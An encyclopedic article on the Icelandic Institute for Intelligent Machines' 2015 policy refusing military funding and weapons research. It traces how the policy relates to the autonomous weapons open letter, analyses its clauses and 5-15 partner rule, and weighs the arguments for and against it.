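# The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines' 2015 policy against military funding and weapons research

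## The institute and the 2015 debate on autonomous weapons

On 31 August 2015 the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a small non-profit artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in Reykjavik, announced an Ethics Policy for Peaceful R&D. Under the policy, IIIM refuses military funding, turns down projects meant to hurt people or invade their privacy, and does not work with partners that have substantial military funding. IIIM (2015) presented the policy as the first of its kind and reported that every employee and board member supported it. The policy is still in force, and its current text, *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, is dated 6 April 2025.

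Thirty-four days before IIIM announced its policy, AI researchers meeting in Buenos Aires released an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and more than ten thousand people signed it within about a day. IIIM had made its plan for such a policy public in May 2014, more than a year before the letter, so the idea for the policy did not come from the letter.

### An institute between university and industry

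Kristinn R. Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, started IIIM in 2009 to get research results into use faster. Iceland was then looking for ways to rebuild its economy after the 2008 financial crash. Thórisson told Allan (2015), in the *Iceland Review* profile *Master and Servant*, that academics think ten years ahead and often wait a year or more to see their work in print, while a company needs working results within two or three years. IIIM is on the university's campus and works closely with its School of Computer Science and its AI laboratory, which Thórisson co-founded.

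By 2015 the institute had projects with about a dozen companies. Its researchers worked with Össur, an Icelandic prosthetics maker, using machine learning to make artificial limbs adapt better to their wearers. They were also developing software for the National Commissioner of the Icelandic Police, for use on the mobile devices that officers carry on patrol. Two IIIM researchers had left to found a virtual reality games studio, Aldin Dynamics, the institute's first spin-off.

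Alongside this applied work, IIIM researches general machine intelligence, meaning machines that can learn many different tasks. IIIM's newsletter *Volume Three Issue One* (2014) gives the example of a program that has learned to read handwritten digits in postal codes on shipping labels. Almost nothing it has learned helps it read handwritten letters. Under a three-year European Union grant, IIIM was trying to build systems that acquire many skills at once. The learning component would pass a range of promising actions, rather than a single best one, to a higher-level component that would weigh the system's competing goals.

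Thórisson's own work has the same aim. He built conversational agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with Honda on a humanoid robot, and later developed a software architecture that learns complex skills by observation and programs itself.

Much of the institute's money came from the Icelandic state. According to Allan, IIIM received ISK 400 million (about USD 3.1 million) from the Icelandic Centre for Research, which supported AI and simulation technology as one of three centres of excellence between 2009 and 2015. That averages roughly half a million dollars a year, and Allan put IIIM's funding at about half of what similar initiatives abroad received. The rest came from competitive grants and projects with industry. The programme was ending in the year of the policy, and IIIM wanted to become self-sufficient, so the institute was ruling out one class of funder just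 as it needed to find others. It seems to have found enough funding, since IIIM's *Iceland's AI readiness* describes the institute as self-sustaining, and the American networking company Cisco has paid for part of its research.

### Autonomous weapons and military money

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. An armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit a set description is one example. The definition excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. The classification depends on who or what chooses the target, however automated the weapon's flight or navigation is.

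Governments had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. When they first discussed them in 2014, France and the United States said it was too early to write one, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Military funding of AI research extends well beyond autonomous weapons. Armed forces pay for vehicles, logistics and basic research as well as arms, and many researchers who would never build a weapon have taken such money. IIIM's board wrote in *Volume Four Issue One* (2015), the newsletter that carried the policy, that military authorities had funded a significant part of all past AI research and still supported a large portion of the most advanced work. Thórisson made a stronger claim in the interview with Allan, saying that the rest of the world was content to fund AI research "mostly through military money". Neither he nor the board gave a figure.

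Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, is a more concrete example of how the money flows. In 2014 the company, founded five years earlier by University of Waterloo graduates, had 56 employees. Its clients included Google and the Canadian Space Agency, as well as the defence departments of Canada and the United States.

### From the first calls for a ban to August 2015

The campaign against autonomous weapons took shape in 2013. In April, Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on them, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In October, 270 roboticists, AI experts and other technologists called for a ban in a letter, according to Stanford CIS's *This Military Robotics Company Vows To Never Make A Killer Robot*. The International Committee for Robot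 Arms Control (ICRAC) also ran a petition for a ban that year, which had nearly 300 signatories according to ICRAC's *Canada's leading robot company rejects killer robots*.

In November 2013 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. It took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014 and was the first time governments had met on the subject, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014). The main point of agreement was that humans should keep "meaningful control" over decisions to target and attack. There was less agreement about the law. The Arms Control Association quoted Matthew Waxman, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, who said many states thought existing international law already provided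 a robust framework, while Heyns argued that new legal concepts would be necessary. The meeting ended without a formal outcome, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), though the chair circulated a summary.

Three months later, on 13 August 2014, Clearpath published its own pledge. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted it in full in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) and believed Clearpath was the first company to make one. Clearpath promised not to manufacture weaponised robots that take humans out of the decision, and it supported an international ban. It said it would continue to supply autonomous systems to its military clients, especially for work that also has civilian uses, such as moving supplies, scouting and rescuing people. It also acknowledged that a company with such clients had more to lose than others by taking this position.

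Governments met in Geneva a second time from 13 to 17 April 2015, and Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the meeting. The mandate, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces, was again only to discuss the questions the technology raised. The chair was to report to the treaty's members later that year.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the purpose of the open letter of 28 July 2015 was to "help move the UN talks along". He announced the letter with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) credits Russell with the idea. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped to organise the letter.

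The signatories argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, and that if any major military power developed them, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military would be able to mass-produce them. They would eventually reach the black market, where terrorists and dictators could buy them. The signatories acknowledged that machines could spare the lives of an army's own soldiers, but answered that this would also make it easier to go to war. They also worried that AI weapons could set off a public backlash against the whole field of AI. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

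The number of signatures grew quickly, so published figures differ. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* gives some 1,500 at the release and more than 17,000 about a week later. In between, on 29 July, Tegmark (2015) reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people in *Open letter on AI weapons*. A later copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) has 20,171 names, including 2,981 researchers in the field. The total has since reached 34,378. The signatories include the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The figure of 2,981 is more useful for judging what AI researchers thought, since most of the other signatories worked outside the field.

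### Whether the letter prompted the policy

IIIM followed with its announcement on 31 August, saying that the policy had been "several years in the making". Earlier IIIM publications support this claim, although an institute that wants credit for being first has an interest in making it.

In the summer of 2013 IIIM hired Thorbjörn Kristjánsson, a philosophy student, to study the risks of current and future AI. Thórisson supervised the work with Morten Dige of Aarhus University, where Kristjánsson was writing a master's thesis on modern warfare and just war theory. IIIM's *Shortlisted for the Student Innovation Award* describes a project that centred on the military use of AI and also covered surveillance, data mining and cyberwarfare. Part of it dealt with ethical guidelines that a responsible laboratory might adopt, and IIIM hoped to base its own rules of conduct on them. IIIM lists a technical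 report by Kristjánsson and Thórisson, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: Risks & Responsibilities*, among its 2013 publications.

Neither the open letter nor Clearpath's pledge can have given IIIM the idea for its policy, because IIIM had already described the plan in a news post in early May 2014, nearly fifteen months before the letter and three months before the pledge. A week earlier, Hawking had warned in The Independent that AI could be humanity's last great achievement, and IIIM pointed out in the post that its own intern had said much the same in an Icelandic newspaper in February. It said that Kristjánsson's study was providing the background for a new "Ethics Policy Regarding Funding Sources", which it expected to take effect later that year, and that it aimed to be the first AI research institute with an institute-wide policy against misuse of its technology. IIIM repeated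 the plan in its August 2014 newsletter.

IIIM's publications from the time of the announcement support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The reading list in the August 2015 newsletter includes Clearpath's pledge, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, but not the open letter. IIIM (2015) explained the policy in a post of 3 September, which begins with the Patriot Act and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance and also omits the letter. The reading list is weak evidence because its latest item with a visible date is a Wall Street Journal post of 8 June 2015, so IIIM may have compiled the list before the letter existed.

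Publicity around the letter may still have persuaded IIIM to finish its policy, or to announce it when it did, but it may equally have had no effect. IIIM had expected to have the policy in place in 2014 and missed that date by at least eight months, and neither the announcement nor the newsletter explains the delay. The policy's rules do not mention autonomous weapons, so their wording does not show whether the letter had any influence. The wider debate of 2013 is a more plausible outside influence. It began a few months before Kristjánsson's study and covered many of the same issues, although IIIM did not name it as the origin.

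It is unclear whether Thórisson signed the letter. The announcement, the newsletter and the September post do not mention a signature. He is not among the fourteen notable signatories highlighted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but the letter had more than 20,000 signatories. In August 2017 he was one of 116 founders of robotics and AI companies who signed a follow-up letter to the United Nations about the same weapons, as IIIM's *Leading AI Experts Call for Ban on Killer Robots* reported.

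### A ban for states and a rule for one laboratory

The letter and the policy both express concern about an AI arms race, but the letter calls on states to prohibit one class of weapon, while the policy restricts the institute's own funding and research. The letter's signatories did not commit to changing their own research, and those with defence grants could keep them. The letter also acknowledges that AI can make battlefields safer, especially for civilians. Clearpath's position was consistent with the letter, since the company supported the ban and kept its military clients.

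IIIM could not have taken that position under its own policy, which covers all military funding, whatever its purpose. The letter does not object to an army grant for a search-and-rescue robot, but IIIM would almost certainly have to decline it. In its newsletter, IIIM illustrated the difference, probably unintentionally, by printing a picture of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone, next to the policy. The letter's proposed ban does not cover the Reaper as long as a human operator picks its targets, but IIIM would refuse to work on it in either case. The policy also covers privacy and surveillance, which the letter does not address.

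The policy's reach is also small because it binds only one institute, in Reykjavik. But IIIM's board could adopt it on its own, while a ban on autonomous weapons needs governments to agree. The treaty's members were due to discuss autonomous weapons again at a review conference on 16–20 November 2026. In its briefing for that meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was still asking whether they would open negotiations.

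## What the policy forbids and how its rules work

The policy has five short clauses, numbered 1, 2, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. IIIM (2015) printed them in its August newsletter, and they have hardly changed since. Two web copies of the earlier text, IIIM's *Civilian AI Policy* and *Ethics Policy*, differ from the newsletter's clauses by a single comma. IIIM rewrote parts of the introduction and preamble for the April 2025 version, but its clauses match those web copies word for word, so anything unclear in the 2015 rules is still unclear.

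Under clause 1, IIIM aims to "advance scientific understanding of the world" and to enable people to use that knowledge for the benefit of humankind. Only the other four clauses prohibit anything. Clauses 2 and 2.1 concern a project's purpose, clause 2.2 the source of its money, and clause 2.3 IIIM's partners. A project has to comply with all four, so IIIM may have to turn down harmless work because of who is paying for it.

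### Forbidden purposes

Under clause 2, IIIM will not undertake any project or activity "intended to" do any of the following:

- **2a:** physically injure "any person" or cause them "severe emotional distress"
- **2b:** intrude on anyone's privacy or breach their human rights, as the United Nations declaration on human rights defines them
- **2c:** "be applied to unlawful activities"
- **2d:** "commit or prepare for any act of violence or war"

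These clauses overlap a good deal. 2a and 2d both forbid a guided missile, and 2b forbids a program for secretly reading someone's email, as does 2c in most countries. The words "any person" in 2a leave no exception for enemy soldiers or criminals, and "severe emotional distress" extends the rule to things that are not weapons, such as software for harassing people online. 2c probably adds the least, because it does not specify which country's law counts and most military work is legal.

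The words "prepare for" in 2d matter most for military work. Armed forces spend most of their time preparing for wars they may never fight, and the clause has no exception for self-defence. On a plain reading, IIIM could not help build a system that shoots down incoming missiles. One could argue that an "act of war" means an attack, and that a purely defensive system does not prepare for one. Thórisson's explanation to Allan leaves some room for this argument, because he objected to technologies "whose main purpose is to kill", a narrower class than everything an army uses. But the board's clause is broader than his remark, and IIIM has not explained how it would treat defensive work.

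The word "intended" limits all four prohibitions. If IIIM wrote a program that matches faces to find missing people, and a secret police force later bought it, IIIM would not have broken clause 2, even if the risk had been easy to foresee. The clause also does not specify whose intention counts when IIIM, a client and a funder want different things from the same project.

In a notice of 3 September 2015, a few days after the announcement, IIIM described the policy in much wider terms, as barring funding and collaborations whose results have the "potential to harm citizens". This cannot be the working rule, because the board wrote in the policy's preamble that the potential of all such technology to do harm is increasing. An institute that refused every project with that potential would have to stop doing AI research.

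Under clause 2.1, IIIM will not take part in a project, alone or with others, if there is "any reasonable evidence" of the activities in 2a to 2d. The clause matters most for joint projects, where IIIM has to infer its partner's intentions. The standard of proof is fairly low. IIIM would not need an admission from the partner; a tender document listing the same software as part of a weapon would presumably be enough. The clause does not define "reasonable" or require IIIM to look for evidence. It seems to apply to projects already under way, but it has no procedure for leaving one.

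### Military money

Clause 2.2 bars IIIM from accepting military funding, which it defines as funds "explicitly intended for furthering a military agenda" or for preparing or committing an act of war. This rules out some projects that clause 2 would allow. For example, software that schedules nurses at an army hospital would not injure anyone or invade anyone's privacy, but IIIM would have to refuse a defence ministry's money to build it if the stated purpose of the money was to support the army.

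The word "explicitly" is hard to interpret. Defence agencies pay for a lot of basic research, and a call for proposals may describe only a scientific problem, such as how a program can learn from a handful of examples. IIIM could take this money if only the grant's stated purpose counts, but not if the purpose of the agency's whole budget counts, because the agency exists to serve the armed forces. IIIM would almost certainly have to decline, because two passages support the stricter reading. In the preamble, the board contrasts military-funded research with "projects directly and exclusively targeting peaceful civilian purposes", and clause 2.3 bars collaboration with any body that military authorities control.

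The definition is weaker against dual use, where the same research can serve civilian and military ends. For example, a civilian innovation agency might fund navigation software for rescue drones that an arms manufacturer later uses in attack drones. Neither the money nor the intention would be military, so IIIM could accept the grant even if everyone involved foresaw the later use. A funder with a military aim could also keep that aim out of the paperwork. IIIM would then have to rely on clause 2.1 and hope that evidence of the real purpose emerged.

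The newsletter and web versions differ by one comma, which is in this definition. Without the comma, "explicitly intended" can describe "groups", so that military funding would mean money for groups with a military purpose. With it, the phrase more naturally describes the funds. IIIM has kept the comma in its current text, so the purpose of the money is the better guide to what counts as military funding.

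### Partners and the 5-15 rule

Clause 2.3 bars IIIM from collaborating with any organisation that military authorities control, or whose "existence or operation" military funding explicitly sponsors, "whether in part or in whole". A defence ministry's own laboratory is one example. For civilian institutions that have done military-funded projects, the clause adds what IIIM calls the 5-15 rule, which excludes an institution if 15% or more of its projects in the past five years had military funding.

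For example, if a laboratory ran 40 projects in those five years and six had military funding, the share is exactly 15% and IIIM cannot work with the laboratory. If only five did, the share is 12.5% and the laboratory is eligible, but the joint project must still have an acceptable purpose and non-military funding.

| Partner's projects in five years | Most military-funded projects it may have | Fewest that exclude it |
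|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 (16.7%) |
| 7 | 1 (14.3%) | 2 (28.6%) |
| 20 | 2 (10%) | 3 (15%) |
| 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 6 (15%) |
| 100 | 14 (14%) | 15 (15%) |

The rule is strictest for small partners. A single military project disqualifies a company that has had six projects or fewer, while a university department with a hundred projects can have had fourteen military ones. This affects IIIM because many of its potential partners are small. According to the same newsletter, IIIM had just joined with CADIA, the AI laboratory at Reykjavik University, to offer Icelandic start-ups help with research and development.

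A partner can also become eligible again, because the five-year window moves. Suppose a laboratory runs eight projects a year, two of them for the military, a 25% share. It then replaces the military projects with civilian ones. After two years, six of its last 40 projects are military, or 15%, and IIIM must still refuse to work with it. After three years, four are, or 10%, and the laboratory becomes eligible. The rule gives other laboratories a small reason to give up military work, if they care about working with IIIM.

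The rule's main weakness is that it counts projects instead of money. A laboratory with 35 civilian projects worth $100,000 each and five military ones worth $700,000 each gets half its project income from the military. It still passes, because only five of its 40 projects, or 12.5%, are military. Another laboratory might have 34 civilian projects worth $100,000 each and six military ones worth $10,000 each. The military provides less than 2% of its project income, but IIIM has to exclude it because 15% of its projects are military.

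The result also depends on what counts as a project and as an institution. A partner that bundled six defence contracts into one programme could lower its share without doing any less military work. A robotics department might have military funding for 12 of its 20 projects and belong to a university where the overall share is 5%. The policy does not specify whether IIIM should test the department or the university. It is also unclear whether a company's sale of an ordinary product to an army counts as a military-funded project. If it does, IIIM might have been unable to work with Clearpath, which kept its military clients and whose pledge IIIM recommended to its readers.

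Read literally, the clause also contradicts itself. A laboratory with military funding for 12.5% of its projects passes the 5-15 rule, but military money sponsors its operation "in part", so the opening ban should exclude it. If the ban covered every such case, the 15% threshold would have no purpose. The most sensible way to reconcile the two is to apply the ban to an organisation's core funding and the 5-15 rule to individual projects. IIIM would then refuse any institute that a defence ministry helps to keep running, however small the contribution, but could work with a civilian university that has a few defence grants.

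Another possible reading is that the opening ban covers current military funding and the 5-15 rule covers earlier projects, since the rule is for institutions "with a history of" military-funded projects. A university with even one active defence grant would then be off limits until the grant ended. This reading is much stricter and would rule out a large number of technical universities. IIIM has not said which reading it uses.

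The press release of 31 August 2015 describes a stricter rule than the 15% threshold. In it, IIIM announced a stance against working with any organisation "even partially funded by military in the last five years". The laboratory with five military projects out of 40 would fail that test. Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) repeated the stricter version almost word for word, so its readers got the impression of a total ban. The clauses are the better guide to what IIIM may do, because the board adopted them and not the press release.

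### Software for the police

IIIM's software for Icelandic police patrols is a useful test of the policy because it is a real project and the policy applies to "all current and future activities" of the institute. Allan covered both the project and the new policy in one article, and reported Thórisson's hope that such projects would show how the institute serves society.

The rules on money and partners do not prevent this. Iceland has no standing army, and its police are a civilian body whose budget is not military funding under clause 2.2. No clause like 2.3 covers police forces or intelligence services, even though the policy's introduction names government spying on law-abiding citizens as one of the two threats IIIM wanted to address.

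Whether the project's purpose conflicted with 2b depends largely on what the software does with personal data, which Allan does not describe. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy, so 2b would probably allow a program that lets an officer check a driving licence under ordinary legal rules, but not one that tracks people who are not suspected of anything. 2d is relevant because police officers sometimes use force. Software that sends a patrol to the right address may contribute to a violent arrest, but nobody would normally call that its purpose. There is no evidence that the project broke the policy, but that judgment depends heavily on the word "intended". Under the "potential to harm citizens" standard from IIIM's September notice, almost any police software would be doubtful.

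### Who applies the rules

None of the versions names anyone to check projects or partners. They set out no procedure for doubtful cases, do not require partners to disclose their funding, and state no consequence if IIIM breaks a rule. Thórisson acknowledged in the August newsletter that "the details of execution remain to be fleshed out". The April 2025 version adds no such details, and IIIM does not seem to have published them elsewhere. There is no known public report of IIIM turning down a grant or a partner because of the policy.

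This may matter less in a small institute than in a large one, because the director can know every project personally and employees who all backed the policy are likely to object if a project seems to break it. But IIIM does not have the information it needs to apply the 5-15 rule properly, which is a list of the partner's projects over five years and who paid for each. Private companies rarely publish such lists, and some military contracts are secret, so IIIM would often have to take the partner's word.

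The policy is also a statement by IIIM's own board, which could presumably change it or make an exception. The clauses give outsiders no way to enforce them.

### Restrictions on released software

The policy also does little to restrict how others use IIIM's work afterwards. A university that passes the 5-15 rule could use the results of a joint project in a defence project the following year. If IIIM published a program under an ordinary open-source licence, an arms manufacturer could download it without IIIM breaking any of its own rules.

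Thórisson also wrote the CADIA Clause with Brent Britton, which anyone can add to a software licence. As IIIM describes it, the clause relies on general copyright law to stop people from using the software for military purposes or unethical activities. IIIM put the clause's icon on the cover of the newsletter that carried the policy. The clause complements the policy's limits on IIIM's funding and partners by restricting what people can do with a program after its release. But the policy does not require IIIM to put the clause in its own licences.

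A later proposal, *Civil Software Licenses* by Jaeger and Geiger of the University of Tübingen in Germany, has the same aim and much more detailed reasoning. It offers two standard licences built around a short "Civil Clause". The clause bars the use of a program in weapons and its sale to or use by "entities legally authorized to initiate force against persons". These include armies, police forces and intelligence services, and in some countries prisons and private security firms. Anyone who builds on the program must pass on the same restriction. Jaeger and Geiger exclude whole organisations because software can support a weapon without being part of one, as it does in a surveillance drone that identifies targets.

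Jaeger and Geiger's licences and IIIM's policy lead to opposite results in several cases. Jaeger and Geiger allow military-funded research on general object detection, although the military funder could not use the resulting software. IIIM would refuse the funding. The Icelandic police could not use any program covered by the Civil Clause, but IIIM was writing a program for them. Jaeger and Geiger would let a conglomerate that makes smartphones and warships use the software in its phones but not in its ships. IIIM would have to work out how many of the company's projects had military funding.

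A licence has one clear advantage over the policy because the copyright holder can sue. Jaeger and Geiger, who note that they are not lawyers, concede that many countries protect their armed forces from lawsuits. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because armies mostly buy their weapons from companies, which do not necessarily have the same protection. They also expect many users to respect the terms without the threat of a lawsuit. To keep the terms clear, they leave out acts that are already illegal, such as terrorism, and avoid vague words like "evil". By that reasoning, IIIM could have dropped 2c from its policy.

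Licences of this kind also have drawbacks. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude a field of activity, so Jaeger and Geiger call theirs "civil open source". The CADIA Clause would face the same objection because it excludes military use. Programmers also cannot combine software under the Civil Clause with code under the GNU General Public License, one of the best-known free-software licences. Copyright protects the code but not the idea behind it. If IIIM publishes a new learning method in a journal, neither the policy nor a software licence prevents an arms manufacturer from reading the article and writing its own program.

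## The reasons IIIM gave and the objections to them

IIIM made six arguments in the policy's introduction and preamble, in an editorial by Thórisson, and in statements to the press. These arguments make two different claims. The first is that refusing military work reduces harm. To support this, IIIM would need evidence that a military project stopped or slowed down because the institute stayed out, or that other laboratories followed its example. The second is that refusal keeps IIIM from being complicit in harm, whatever anyone else does, which IIIM can support with evidence about its own money, projects and partners alone.

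### Human misuse and machine takeover

In an editorial in IIIM's August 2015 newsletter, Thórisson asked whether it is ethical to create intelligent machines. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had by then warned about AI, and Thórisson wanted to separate his concern from theirs. He described two kinds of catastrophe. In the first, a machine acquires free will and decides to enslave or kill humanity. He dismissed this as science fiction because it relies on assumptions about future machines' motives and design that nobody can yet check. In the second, which he found much more plausible, people use AI to do harm.

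His main example was spying. During the Cold War, governments hired hundreds of thousands of citizens to spy on their neighbours, and he thought a few PCs with AI software could soon do the same work. He considered AI more controllable than nuclear weapons but easier to use in secret. In a late September interview, The Reykjavík Grapevine's *Not Scary* (2015), he said his biggest concern was that a small elite could control everyone else through privileged access to powerful technology. He concluded in the editorial that creating intelligent machines is not unethical and that what matters is how people use them.

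His case against the takeover scenario is weaker than his case for worrying about misuse, because if nobody can know what will motivate future machines, he cannot rule out dangerous motives. But the policy does not depend on this point, since the risk of misuse is a reason to refuse a weapons contract whether or not machines could seize power.

The focus on misuse leaves a gap, because IIIM's policy forbids projects "intended to" cause harm and so does not deal with accidents. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) distinguishes misuse from accidents, in which a system does harm although people use it as intended, and from unintended effects on society at large.

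### Military money and the arms race

IIIM's main argument against military funding is that military authorities pay for a large part of advanced AI research, so research with hostile applications outweighs research with peaceful ones. It also argues that growing military research can fuel an arms race, and that reducing the imbalance may make conflict less likely. IIIM concludes that it should work only for civilian purposes, which Thórisson described to Allan as a way to "counterbalance" military funding elsewhere.

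IIIM softened the first premise in April 2025. The preamble now refers to "a significant portion" of basic research instead of "a large portion" of the most advanced research, as it did in 2015, and acknowledges that applied research for civilian use has grown greatly in the past decade. The board still finds a "large and disconcerting imbalance", but the new wording supports that conclusion less strongly, since a significant portion could be well under half.

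Recent American figures fit the softer wording better. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) breaks down federal spending on AI research and development by agency. The table below totals the entries for the defence department, including its research agency, DARPA. The broader measure also counts AI work within other computing programmes, such as medical data analysis.

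| Fiscal year | Defence spending on dedicated AI programmes | Share of federal total | Share on the broader measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $682 million | 30% | 21% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $754 million | 32% | 20% |
| 2026 (request) | $582 million | 32% | 23% |

These shares are substantial, but they do not support Thórisson's remark that the world funds AI research mostly through the military. They cover one country and date from about ten years after the remark, so they cannot show whether it was true in 2015. They also leave out company research, which would lower the military share, and classified programmes, which would raise it. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* notes the omission of classified programmes.

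The military share looks much larger if one counts weapons development and purchases. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is almost 20 times the $2.8 billion the government had requested for all unclassified AI research in fiscal 2026. But only part of the Pentagon's request, which covers drones and autonomous systems, would pay for research. Most of the money also depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

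Military money can also influence what researchers study without paying for most of their work. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, searched 7,187 documents from American defence grant calls issued between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. Even calls for "basic" research often linked the work to battlefield uses. One fellowship invited "blue sky" ideas but required them to relate to long-term national security needs. Another call, for research on laser-based remote sensing, suggested artillery targeting as a use. The calls are good evidence of what the military wanted from researchers, but weaker evidence of what the researchers produced, because the study did not examine the finished projects.

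Even if all three premises are true, IIIM's refusal may change nothing, because a defence ministry can give the same grant to another laboratory. If IIIM turned down as much military money as it used to get from the Icelandic state each year, the sum would equal about 1/1,500 of what the American defence department spent on dedicated AI programmes in 2025.

IIIM argued that others might follow its example. In its press release, it said it had launched the policy to open communication with other researchers and citizens and to "motivate action". IIIM's claim that the policy reduces harm therefore depends largely on other laboratories adopting similar rules. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint is enough. They see managing the risks of AI as a collective action problem and want governments to set minimum standards for everyone.

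The objection does not affect the claim about complicity. Someone who refuses to drive for burglars avoids taking part in the burglary, even if they easily find another driver. Thórisson's comments to The Reykjavík Grapevine fit the claim about complicity better than the preamble does, because he said IIIM did not want to participate in activities that could increase instability or heighten tension between countries.

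### Surveillance and cheaper computing

IIIM argues that governments already use advanced technology to spy on law-abiding citizens, that AI could make this significantly worse, and that laboratories therefore have to decide whom their work should benefit. In 2015 it relied on Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA). Without him, it wrote, the public might still not know about the NSA's "pervasive breach of the U.S. constitution".

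In the April 2025 text, IIIM credits "extremely brave individuals" with revealing how governments break their own constitutions and laws, and mentions neither Snowden nor the NSA. This widens the accusation beyond the United States but gives the reader no specific case to check. IIIM also updated its examples of widely used AI, replacing Apple's Siri, Google's search engine and IBM's question-answering system Watson with ChatGPT, humanoid robots and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The new text includes companies among the few who might benefit at everyone else's expense, whereas the 2015 text named only individuals, groups and governments.

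The main difficulty is that an argument against surveillance does not justify refusing all military money. It supports the policy's ban on projects that invade people's privacy, which a civilian agency can fund as easily as an army can. Under the funding rule, IIIM would also have to refuse money from the NSA, which is part of the American defence department. The rule might allow research money from an intelligence agency outside the defence department, and IIIM would then have to judge the project by its purpose.

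IIIM also thinks that laboratories should take a clear position on how their work may be used, because cheaper computers will put advanced automation within reach of anyone who wants it, including people who want to do harm. The prediction about access has held up well. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio clip circulated in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Boulanin and colleagues cite it as an example of how people can misuse civilian AI, although whether it affected the result is still disputed.

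But this premise also counts against the policy, because one laboratory's refusal to supply harmful technology matters less when that technology is easy to get. Rules about funders and partners would not have stopped the Slovak clip, since making one takes neither a defence grant nor a research partner. At most, IIIM can avoid adding to the problem and encourage the companies it works with to think about misuse. That encouragement could be useful, because small and medium-sized companies told Boulanin and colleagues that the harmful uses of civilian technology were rarely a top priority.

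### The responsibility of researchers

Thórisson also argued that researchers have a special duty to help prevent others from abusing the knowledge they produce, because they are the first to work with a new technology. In the newsletter, IIIM compared them to an architect who makes sure that builders follow the blueprint. The comparison fails once a researcher publishes a result, because an architect can inspect the building site but a researcher can't control what readers do with the result.

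Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) respond to this objection in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, a paper for the Science4Peace Forum, whose scientists want public research to stay civilian. They concede that a civil clause, a commitment to do only non-military research, cannot prevent military use of civilian results. But they argue that such clauses make military research harder and strengthen peaceful alternatives. Civilian products are not optimised for military tasks, so someone has to adapt them, and a technology on the open market does not guarantee an army any advantage over its opponents.

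The strength of this reply depends on the technology. Turning a general theory of learning into a weapon takes years of further work, while a finished program for recognising vehicles may need few changes. Altmann and colleagues do not estimate how much delay or extra cost a civil clause causes. Publication also complicates the claim about complicity, because IIIM might have foreseen the use even though it would not have built the weapon. Widder and colleagues criticise scientists who use the label "basic research" to avoid thinking about such connections, and a laboratory could use a peace policy to avoid thinking about them too.

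Sean Welsh thought researchers' special position was a reason to work on battlefield robots rather than avoid them. In August 2015 he explained in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (Welsh, 2015) why he had not signed the open letter on autonomous weapons. He took the usual objections to these weapons seriously, including that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack is proportionate. But he thought AI researchers were best able to solve these problems and perhaps reduce casualties. He wanted them to study military law, find out which of a soldier's tasks a machine could perform, and give policymakers experimental data. He also pointed out that military money had supported valuable civilian work, such as some of Daniel Kahneman's research on fast and slow thinking.

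Welsh's argument is a serious challenge to IIIM, which had recommended another of his articles in its newsletter. If he is right, refusing military work could lead to more deaths, because less careful people would design the weapons. Under its policy, IIIM could study the ethics of autonomous weapons with civilian money but not help an army build safer ones.

One reply is that researchers can reduce the dangers of war without developing weapons. Altmann and colleagues favour research on arms control and on verifying disarmament, and accept that some cooperation with the military can serve peaceful goals. Another is that individual researchers may have little influence over a military programme. Widder and colleagues found that grant calls often praised recent progress and then named a remaining problem as the reason for more military research. Work on making weapons more ethical could be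 used to justify further research in the same way. But Widder and colleagues also found that researchers' ideas shape what the military asks for, which gives Welsh's proposal some support.

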